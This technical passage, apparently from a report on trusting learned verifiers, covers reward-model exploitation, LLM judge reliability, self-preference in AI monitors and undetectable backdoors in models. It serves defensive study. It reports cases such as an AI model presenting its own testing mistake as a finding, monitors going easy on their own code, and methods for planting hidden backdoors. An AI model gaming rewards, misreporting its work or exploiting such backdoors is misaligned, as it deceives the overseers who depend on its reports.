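The simpler use is best-of-*n* selection. A model writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

In training, the model writes responses and an algorithm changes its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective is to maximise the average of

*R*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

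where π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before training. The KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities have moved, in units called nats:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*))

The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kinds of response the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. A larger β keeps the model closer.

Selection can also happen unintentionally, as it would if the company with the customer database let its coding agent revise a rejected change until the judge gave it an 8. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 2% of faulty changes and its errors on successive attempts are independent. An agent that produces only faulty changes then has a 2% chance of passing on its first attempt, but a 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, even without an attack on the judge. The company should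 therefore limit the number of attempts, or measure false acceptances per task instead of per submission.

### When half the gain is error

Let *V* be the true quality of a response, *X* the error in its score and *U* = *V* + *X* the score. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They contribute equally to the variation in *U*, so a response that scores *u* has a true quality of *u*/2 on average, and a gain in score reflects, on average, half as large a gain in quality.

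The largest of 100 draws from a normal curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of *U* is √2, so the highest-scoring of 100 responses scores about 3.55 units above average, while its true quality is about 1.77 units above average. Selecting by true quality would gain 2.51 units, so the imperfect score captures 71% of the possible gain. In this model, that share always equals the correlation between score and quality.

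For a verifier, the overestimate matters as much as the gain. Suppose a response is acceptable if its true quality is at least 2. Among responses that score 3.55, true quality averages 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so about 62% are unacceptable even though their score is well above the threshold. A company can discover this by having people grade the selected responses, but grading a random sample would hide it.

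Still, selection under these assumptions never does harm, because more responses always mean better ones on average. That depends on the normal curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose the reward model also has a fault that adds 20 points to one response in 1,000, whatever its quality:

| Responses to choose from | Score without the fault | True quality without the fault | Score with the fault | True quality with the fault |
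|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.35 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.12 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 14.58 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 22.13 | 1.06 |

Among 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that the fault inflates the score of at least one, and that response is selected even if it is mediocre. The score keeps rising while true quality falls. Among 10,000, the fault inflates the scores of about ten responses, and choosing among them recovers a little quality.

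### Errors with heavy tails

The slight recovery happens because the fault always adds the same 20 points. If errors have a heavy tail, larger samples keep turning up larger errors, and the top-scoring response is usually the one with the largest error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises. If instead large errors become rare faster than any exponential curve, as they do under a normal curve, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

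A KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from the original, does not solve the problem of models exploiting errors in a reward model. Suppose the original model writes a certain bad response once in a million times, and the reward model gives that response 10,000 points. A model that writes it once in 1,000 times gains about 10 points of average reward, yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.006 nats. Kwa and colleagues showed that when rewards are heavy-tailed, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original, though training need not find them. Limiting the range of the score prevents this kind of failure. If a judge grades from 0 to 10, one mistaken score can't outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, but a bad response mistakenly given a 10 still outscores a better one correctly given a 9.

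Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model scores that were close to normally distributed. One test on random token strings was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but a model that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. These reward models therefore seem to have light tails. But the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. For example, if padding an answer raises its score but makes it worse, optimisation can reduce quality without extreme errors.

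### Measurements since the 2022 scaling laws

The best-known measurements of this effect date from 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so they could measure "true" quality as often as they liked. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that the gold score rose like the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

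The normal example explains the square root. If scores follow a normal curve, raising their average by δ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/2, so a divergence of *K* can raise the average by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. It doesn't explain the decline, which requires errors that are larger for the responses that optimisation favours.

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it also shows a similar decline at high KL divergence. When there is a separate reward model, retraining it on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

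The curve can also have other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of selection by Khalaf and colleagues, which found conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Inaccurate scores don't always cause a decline. For example, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong about each response but still ranks them perfectly.

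Changing a prompt can be enough to exploit a metric, without any change to the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score* describes a 2026 experiment by Wahi that measured how well a model's explanations matched the expected ones. One change to the prompt raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had begun to imitate the vocabulary of the expected explanations and was no more precise at identifying defects. Tuning prompts against a judge's grades could raise those grades in the same way.

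Developers would most like to know how far they can optimise with a given amount of preference data. The 2022 study varied the amount of data but did not derive an explicit law for its effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that later research has often taken the reward model as given. Until there is such a law, developers have to measure quality some other way during training to detect the decline.

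### Training on responses that two reward models dispute

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before optimising against it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues did this with Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write responses that score above average on the target reward model but low on a second one. Such disagreement suggests that a response is unlike the training data and probably poor. An attacker using this method would need many scores from the target, but not its weights.

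The researchers attacked three highly ranked reward models. They counted an attack as successful if an evaluator agreed that the target had given the higher score to the worse of two responses:

| Target | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
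| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The three reward models had different faults. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. In the second row, Llama 405B confirmed far fewer successes than people did. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the same responses may fool AI judges too. Part of the gap may also come from a stricter rule for the AI judges, whose verdicts counted only if they were the same in both orders of presentation.

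To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each bad response with an ordinary response that scored above average and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds, when, they report, the attack was "no longer successful". Models trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with conventional ones. In the synthetic tests, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and less. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar to each other.

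"No longer successful" means that this particular search stopped finding errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, a reward model overrates 50 kinds of bad response and the second model also overrates 30 of them. The search relies on disagreement between the two models, so it can find at most the other 20. Once training has removed those, every attack fails, but the 30 shared errors remain. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. They also always used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker, and a different attacker might find other faults. A more informative test would use a third reward model or human graders who had no part in the search.

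The second reward model is part of the trusted base because it decides which responses become examples of bad work. No person checks these labels before training. If the second model gives a low score to an unusual but excellent response, the target learns to do the same.

Disagreement between reward models is also less useful as a warning about ordinary responses. Among the responses that Adv-RM found in a synthetic test, greater disagreement was correlated with lower quality (−0.70), but among ordinary responses there was almost no correlation (−0.05). Penalising all disagreement during training would therefore mostly add noise.

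### Using a reward model to find its own errors

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for a reward model's errors using only that model's scores as a guide. One language model, trained on people's preferences, writes good responses, and the scores steer it towards those the reward model rates badly. Another, trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed, writes bad responses, and the scores steer it towards those the reward model rates well. REFORM treats a response as good or bad according to which language model wrote it, so both language models become part of the trusted base.

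The researchers applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, then retrained it on the enlarged dataset. The text describes the addition as 5%, but the reported dataset sizes grew by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 for Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and from 73,907 to 81,297 for BeaverTails, a second safety dataset. Adding two new pairs for each selected pair would explain the difference. A competing method, RRM, enlarged the same datasets eightfold.

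On unaltered test pairs, the retrained reward model agreed with people slightly less often:

| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Each test used 512 pairs, so the declines amount to about three and nine pairs, too few to show a real loss. A bigger concern is that both versions disagree with people's choices on roughly a third of the pairs. Some of that disagreement may reflect disputable labels, but a developer should still know the rate before using such a score to approve anything.

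The robustness tests altered responses by adding needless length, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than conventional ones, although they did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalised. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim general robustness, and say that finding every possible failure in text may be infeasible.

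REFORM's clearest advantage over simpler searches was in finding good responses with low scores. It was about as good at finding bad responses with high scores as random changes or prompts that asked for specific kinds of change. Both errors may matter in training, but when a verifier is used to approve actions, the main concern is bad responses with high scores.

### How well judges agree with people

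A judge needs no preference data of its own, so a team can set one up in an afternoon. Whether its grades are any good is a separate matter. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench compares judges with experts' preferences between two answers, while JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong. These six judges show the range:

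| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 |

MT-Bench hardly separates these judges, but JudgeBench does. By a measure that corrects for chance, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that chose it for its MT-Bench result and then used it to check whether code was correct would get verdicts not much more accurate than guessing. Newer models probably do better, but teams still need to test a judge on the kind of case it will decide.

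Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. Its formula is κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e)/(1 − *p*_e). Here *p*_o is the share of cases on which the judge and the experts agree, and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, κ was 34 to 41 points below the raw agreement for every judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, κ was 0.511 and raw agreement was 0.849. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because chance agreement would have to be 69% to produce this gap. Two equally common verdicts give 50%, and three give 33%. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, and κ probably includes them. If so, much of the gap arises because judges are bad at recognising when two answers are equally good.

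Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders. A bias of 0.192 means that one position wins about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest biases, yet both gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test. Swapping the answers can therefore reveal a bias that repeating the test can't. A verifier could approve an answer only if it wins in both orders, which requires twice as many judgments.

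Length had much less effect. Earlier studies had found that judges favoured longer answers, but in all 21 models the correlation between verdict and difference in length was below 0.011. The test used one set of instructions and answers whose length varied naturally, so it doesn't show how these judges would respond to deliberate padding. Judges may also overlook faults in the content. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which judges often failed to notice when researchers had deliberately damaged the facts, reasoning or coherence of texts.

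A judge can agree fairly well with reference scores on average and still be poor at choosing the best response. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across 5,000 prompts. When choosing the best of four responses to each prompt, the judge captured only 21% of the gain available from perfect selection. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Under the normal model, a judge with that correlation would capture 27% of the possible gain. Ties probably account for much of the gap between 27% and 21%, since the judge gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two responses, asking the judge to compare them directly raised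 the captured gain from 21% to 61%.

The software around a judge also needs checking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, defines reliability to include whether software can read the judge's answer and what happens if it can't. A verifier that assigns a default grade to an unreadable answer could approve a change that no judge has graded.

### Preference for a model's own work

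A judge may grade work too generously if both come from the same model. The forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes an early study of this, in which researchers asked GPT-4 and two weaker models to score article summaries from one to five and, separately, to identify the summaries they had written. GPT-4 was much better than the other two at recognising its own.

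A judge that grades its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may really be the best available. A fairer test uses questions that the judge answered wrongly. If it votes for its own wrong answer more often than for another model's equally wrong answer, the difference can't come from the quality of the answers. Without this comparison, a judge that is just uncertain about hard questions can appear to favour itself.

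An independent standard can also show whether a judge is too generous. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published tests of six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. A model that graded its own work on these tasks as good enough would be too generous by that standard. To tell whether it favoured itself or was lenient with everyone, Epoch would also need to have it grade other models' work.

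*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of these tests in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that read only the final write-up could easily have accepted the finding, because the mistake was in the experiment's configuration.

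A model's accuracy in grading its own work also depends on the context. The LessWrong post *self attribution bias when ai monitors go easy on themselves* reports on models that rated actions for risk or correctness. When a monitor judged whether code was correct, its AUC was 0.99 on code from other sources but 0.89 on code it had just written in the same conversation. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect program, it therefore ranked the incorrect one higher 11 times in 100 for its own code, compared with once in 100 for other code. A test that used only stored examples would have missed this drop. Part of the difference may arise because a model has the most trouble recognising its own mistakes, regardless of who appears to have made them.

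The database company can reduce this risk by using a different model as the judge and giving it each change in a new conversation without the agent's earlier messages. It should then measure false acceptances on changes its own agent recently wrote, because using a different model removes only the errors that come from a model judging its own work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge were mostly wrong in the same places.

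## What inspecting a trained model can and cannot rule out

Measured false acceptance rates cover only the cases that somebody tested. Before relying on a judge or a probe, the database company might also want to inspect the component itself for faults that the tests would miss. The hardest faults to find are those planted deliberately. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on almost all inputs, but whoever planted the backdoor knows how to alter an input so that the model gives the answer they want.

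### A compiler that hides its own fault

Ordinary software has a simpler version of this problem. People write and review source code, but hardly anyone reads the executable that a compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explained how an altered compiler can evade this review. His C compiler inserted a second password, known to Thompson, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and it copied its alterations into any new version of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code, and anyone who recompiled the clean source with his compiler would still get an altered compiler and an altered login program.

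Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described this possibility in 1974, in a security study of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Wheeler (2010) recounts in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried his version on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool that would have shown the group what the executable contained.

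For decades there was no practical way to detect such a compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out and proved a method that Henry Spencer had sketched in a short online post in 1998. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was supposedly built from its own source code, it has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
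2. Use the program that results to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the final result with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

The first step produces an executable that looks very different from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But if the suspect compiler has not been corrupted, both executables are translations of the same source code, so they must produce the same output when the second step gives them the same input. The second compiler may be slow, and may even have backdoors, as long as they don't affect this comparison. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that was deliberately corrupted.

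A match proves only that the executable corresponds to the source code. Somebody still has to check the source for malicious instructions, but that is far easier than checking an executable. The method also requires the build to be deterministic, since a single differing bit counts as a mismatch. Wheeler therefore recommends first checking that the suspect compiler can reproduce itself exactly. In his experience this check often fails because organisations don't record everything that went into the original build.

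### Retraining rarely gives the same weights

For a neural network, the training data, code and settings take the place of source code, and the weights take the place of the executable. The equivalent check would be to train the network again on other machines and compare the weights, but the two sets of weights will normally differ even if everyone is honest.

The cause is the same rounding that changes probe scores, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of chip divide them differently. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced,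 so tiny differences grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that three types of NVIDIA chip gave different results even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings.

An auditor who reruns training steps could accept weights that are close to the trainer's but not identical. An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, did this, but other researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could forge the evidence. The trainer could also supply a cryptographic proof of training, but so far such proofs are practical only for simple models.

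Srivastava and colleagues made the auditor's training run produce exactly the same weights as the trainer's. Both sides calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round regularly, which removes most differences between chips. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it in opposite directions, the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it. This reproduced the weights exactly for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. If the weights don't match, the two sides use binary search to find the first saved checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A third party then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

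In September 2026 Gensyn released a larger model, with 1.6 billion parameters, whose training anyone can replay. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the source of every random number, so that an ordinary laptop processor can repeat a training step first run on 48 data-centre chips and get the same bits. Training took 29.5 days and ran about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on roughly a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores lower on benchmarks.

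Nobody can replay the whole run on one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps. A dishonest trainer could replace the weights in a single step, and if volunteers replay a random tenth of the steps, there is a 90% chance that nobody checks that one. Volunteers who use the released tool all run Gensyn's own arithmetic library, so a fault in the library would produce the same wrong result on every machine. Wheeler's method avoids this problem by using an unrelated compiler. The equivalent here would be a second, independently written library that follows the same rules for rounding and the order of operations.

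A complete audit would show that the trainer used the declared data and nothing else. This is valuable because, according to Donaghy and colleagues, a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, and statistical checks of training data can miss them. But the audit would not catch harmful examples that are in the declared data. Someone would have to find them among hundreds of billions of tokens, which is much harder than the equivalent step in Wheeler's case, which he could leave to a code reviewer.

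### What "undetectable" means

Most buyers have only the finished model and can't replay its training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what an inspector can learn from such a model. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

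To define undetectability, they compare two ways of training. One is the honest procedure, which produces a classifier *h*, and the other is the dishonest one, which produces a classifier *h*′ and a key. An inspector is any algorithm *D* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such *D*,

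|P(*D* flags *h*′) − P(*D* flags *h*)| is negligible

Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or 1 over any higher power of *n* as the security parameter *n* grows. In practice, an inspection that flagged 99% of the backdoored classifiers would also flag about 99% of the honest ones. The definition doesn't imply that backdoors are common, or that any particular model has one.

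What an inspection can rule out depends on what the inspector has access to. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box inspector also gets the weights, architecture and training data, and can therefore do everything a black-box inspector can (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general theorem for black-box access and a much narrower one for white-box access. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extend the white-box result to other networks.

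| Result | Which models | Inspector's access | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, general | Classifiers from any training procedure | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, narrow | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | White-box | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers, including modern ones | White-box | Sparse principal component analysis (PCA) is hard |
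| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restrictions on the others | White-box | Nothing unproven; holds up to a small statistical error |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on such functions existing. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers rely on them. The planted clique problem is to detect a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. Sparse PCA means detecting a faint pattern in only a few of many variables, and researchers base its presumed difficulty on that of planted clique.

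The black-box theorem applies directly to a company that rents its judge over the internet. The company can test the judge only by querying it, so no feasible amount of testing can rule out a backdoor of this kind. Reading the weights might help, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that the alteration is hidden from someone who does. But even that reader can't find a single input on which the altered model and the original disagree, so they might see that the network looks odd without being able to demonstrate any misbehaviour.

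In the narrow theorem, the first layer of the network consists of random numbers that training never changes, and only the output layer learns. Large language models have many layers, all of which learn. The theorem still matters in practice because the dishonest company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof of honest training must therefore cover those numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers could generate them jointly. In Open-1B, all the random numbers follow from a seed, so a dishonest trainer has little freedom except in choosing the seed.

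Bogdanov and colleagues point out a weakness in the lattice version of the narrow theorem. The backdoor stays hidden but gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides. Their own backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find comparable changes. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can't detect it, up to an error of about √(*m*/*n*), where the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*. With hundredfold compression, the error is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so an inspector's advantage over guessing is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

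A developer can also use the same secret honestly, by revealing it to prove that they trained the model. Anyone can check the claim with two queries.

Of these results, the one by Choudhary and colleagues applies most closely to the models people actually download. Pre-trained weights don't come from a known random distribution, so there is no obvious honest version to compare a backdoored model with. The researchers therefore add random noise to the original weights and prove that an inspector can't distinguish the backdoored model from this noisy but harmless one. When the original is public, the buyer has the simple defence of comparing the downloaded file with it and asking why they differ.

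In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of inputs from a standard image collection and lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. A buyer who knew the original model's accuracy could notice the larger drops. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones, where 0 is no better than guessing. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on neutralising backdoors without first finding them.

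The white-box question remains open for general models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) distinguishes proofs of undetectability from constructions that have only evaded selected detectors and that a better detector might still catch.

### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A verifier doesn't have to certify a model for all inputs. It could check each input as it arrives and refuse those that seem to activate a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this into a game between an attacker and a defender, played with a class of functions such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

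1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f*\* from the class that gives a different answer on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

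The defender sees the function's full description, but has a chance of detecting a backdoor only because the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could make a function with a backdoor look exactly like one without, by moving an exception already in the function instead of adding one.

Without limits on computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it also determines how many examples a learner needs. The best defender wins with probability

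max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. In this sense, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it.

The defence works by relearning the function from so few examples that they are unlikely to include any altered inputs. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker may alter one input in a million. The defender labels 200,000 random inputs with the suspicious function. There is at least an 80% chance that none of them is altered, in which case a learner trained on them predicts the original function's answer with an error rate of at most 0.5%. The defender compares this prediction with the suspicious function's output on the input being checked, repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The bound in the proof gives the defender a win rate of about 98.5%. If the VC dimension were a million instead, multiplying it by the fraction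 of inputs the attacker may alter would give 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing better than guessing.

This general strategy takes exponential time, but when a class is learnable in polynomial time, a version of the defence also runs in polynomial time. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, for example, the defender can just count the yes-or-no questions on the input's path through the tree. Only about one input in a billion follows a given path of 30 questions, so an input that does is probably the trigger.

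For richer classes, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An obfuscator of this kind rewrites a program so that it behaves as before, but nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it started from. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even when given the full description and the trigger. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. The theorem leaves open whether a method could protect the networks that ordinary training produces.

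### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence against backdoors that works without checking whether a model has one. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. The defence relies on a known regularity in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

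Suppose a model should compute *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 101, the remainder after dividing 7*x* by 101, for whole numbers from 0 to 100. Its trainer has made it answer 0 for *x* = 20, where the correct answer is 39. It is right everywhere else, so it is wrong on about 1% of inputs. A user who needs *f*(20) doesn't ask for it directly. Instead, the user draws a random number *r* from 0 to 100 and computes

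*f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

with all sums modulo 101. For a linear function like this one, the result equals *f*(*x*). If *r* is 50, the model returns 86 for 70 and 47 for 50, and the difference is 39. The method fails only when *r* is 0 or 20, because one of the two queries is then 20 itself. It is right for the other 99 values of *r*, or 98% of the time.

The same argument works wherever the errors are. Because *r* and *x* + *r* are each uniformly random, each query has a 1% chance of hitting an error, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2%. An attacker who chooses *x* gains nothing, because the user draws *r* afterwards. Running the calculation three times with a new *r* each time and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 0.1%. The user needs to know only that the correct function is linear and that the model is usually right, and can confirm the second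 by comparing the model's answers with correct ones on a random sample of inputs.

This method spreads its queries over all possible inputs, and an attacker who corrupted a large share of those would ruin the model's accuracy. Randomised smoothing also queries a model at random points, but only close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

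The trick depends on arithmetic that wraps around. If the inputs are points in a bounded region, such as measurements with a maximum, *x* + *r* may fall outside it or land mostly in a part that the attacker has corrupted. For linear functions, Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through *x*, each uniformly distributed over the region, and extrapolate to *x*. This magnifies small inaccuracies. With *n* input variables, the model's usual error must be about 20*n* times smaller than the error the user can tolerate, or 20,000 times smaller for 1,000 variables. The magnification is smaller if any noise in the correct answers is random and outside an attacker's control. Versions also exist for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

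No similar defence is known for a concept such as deception. The linear method works because the answers for two unrelated inputs determine the answer for a third. Knowing whether two random transcripts are deceptive doesn't determine whether a third is, and it isn't clear what adding two transcripts would mean. A judge could grade several paraphrases of a transcript, but paraphrases stay close to the original, as in smoothing, so one fault may affect them all. The defence also needs a judge that is nearly always right on typical cases, and people would have to agree on the right answers to check that.

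### When the developer is known

The theorems concern a trainer who deliberately builds a backdoor with cryptographic tools. This is a reasonable worry when an anonymous account has uploaded a judge to a public repository. If the developer is known, the backdoor would have to come from a dishonest company or an insider with control over training. For most companies, an employee loosening a threshold is a more likely problem.

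An outsider who can only slip examples into the training data is weaker than the trainer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect such tampering to usually leave statistical traces in the model, so inspection is still worthwhile against this attacker.

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere without anyone planning it. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. In that case, the model's history may help more than its weights. Even in their impossibility proof, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger. Developers have access to their model's history through its training data, code and checkpoints, as long as they keep them.

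One of the database company's two learned components is a probe with a few thousand weights. Training it on saved activations should take minutes on an ordinary processor. Two employees could each train it on a separate machine and compare the results bit for bit. Both would use software that fixes the order of every sum, and the same random seed, which neither of them chose alone. They could also read a large share of the labelled examples. These checks would largely rule out a planted fault in the probe's weights, but not in the model whose activations it reads.

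The judge is harder to deal with because the company can neither retrain it nor read its weights. A backdoor in the judge is useful only to someone who holds the key and can influence the text the judge grades, so the company should at least know who can influence that text. This group includes the employee who makes the request and anyone whose text the coding agent might copy into a change, such as a customer who fills in the notes field of an account.

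## Attestation of a learned verifier

The database company's probe has to run next to the coding agent, on rented servers. The cloud company's administrators could replace the probe's weights, change a setting, or skip the check and return an invented score, and the database company would see only the score. Remote attestation provides signed evidence of which software produced that score.

### From a hash to a signed record

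Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Early TEEs had room for little more than one small program, but newer ones hold a complete virtual machine. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. For the probe, it would have four steps:

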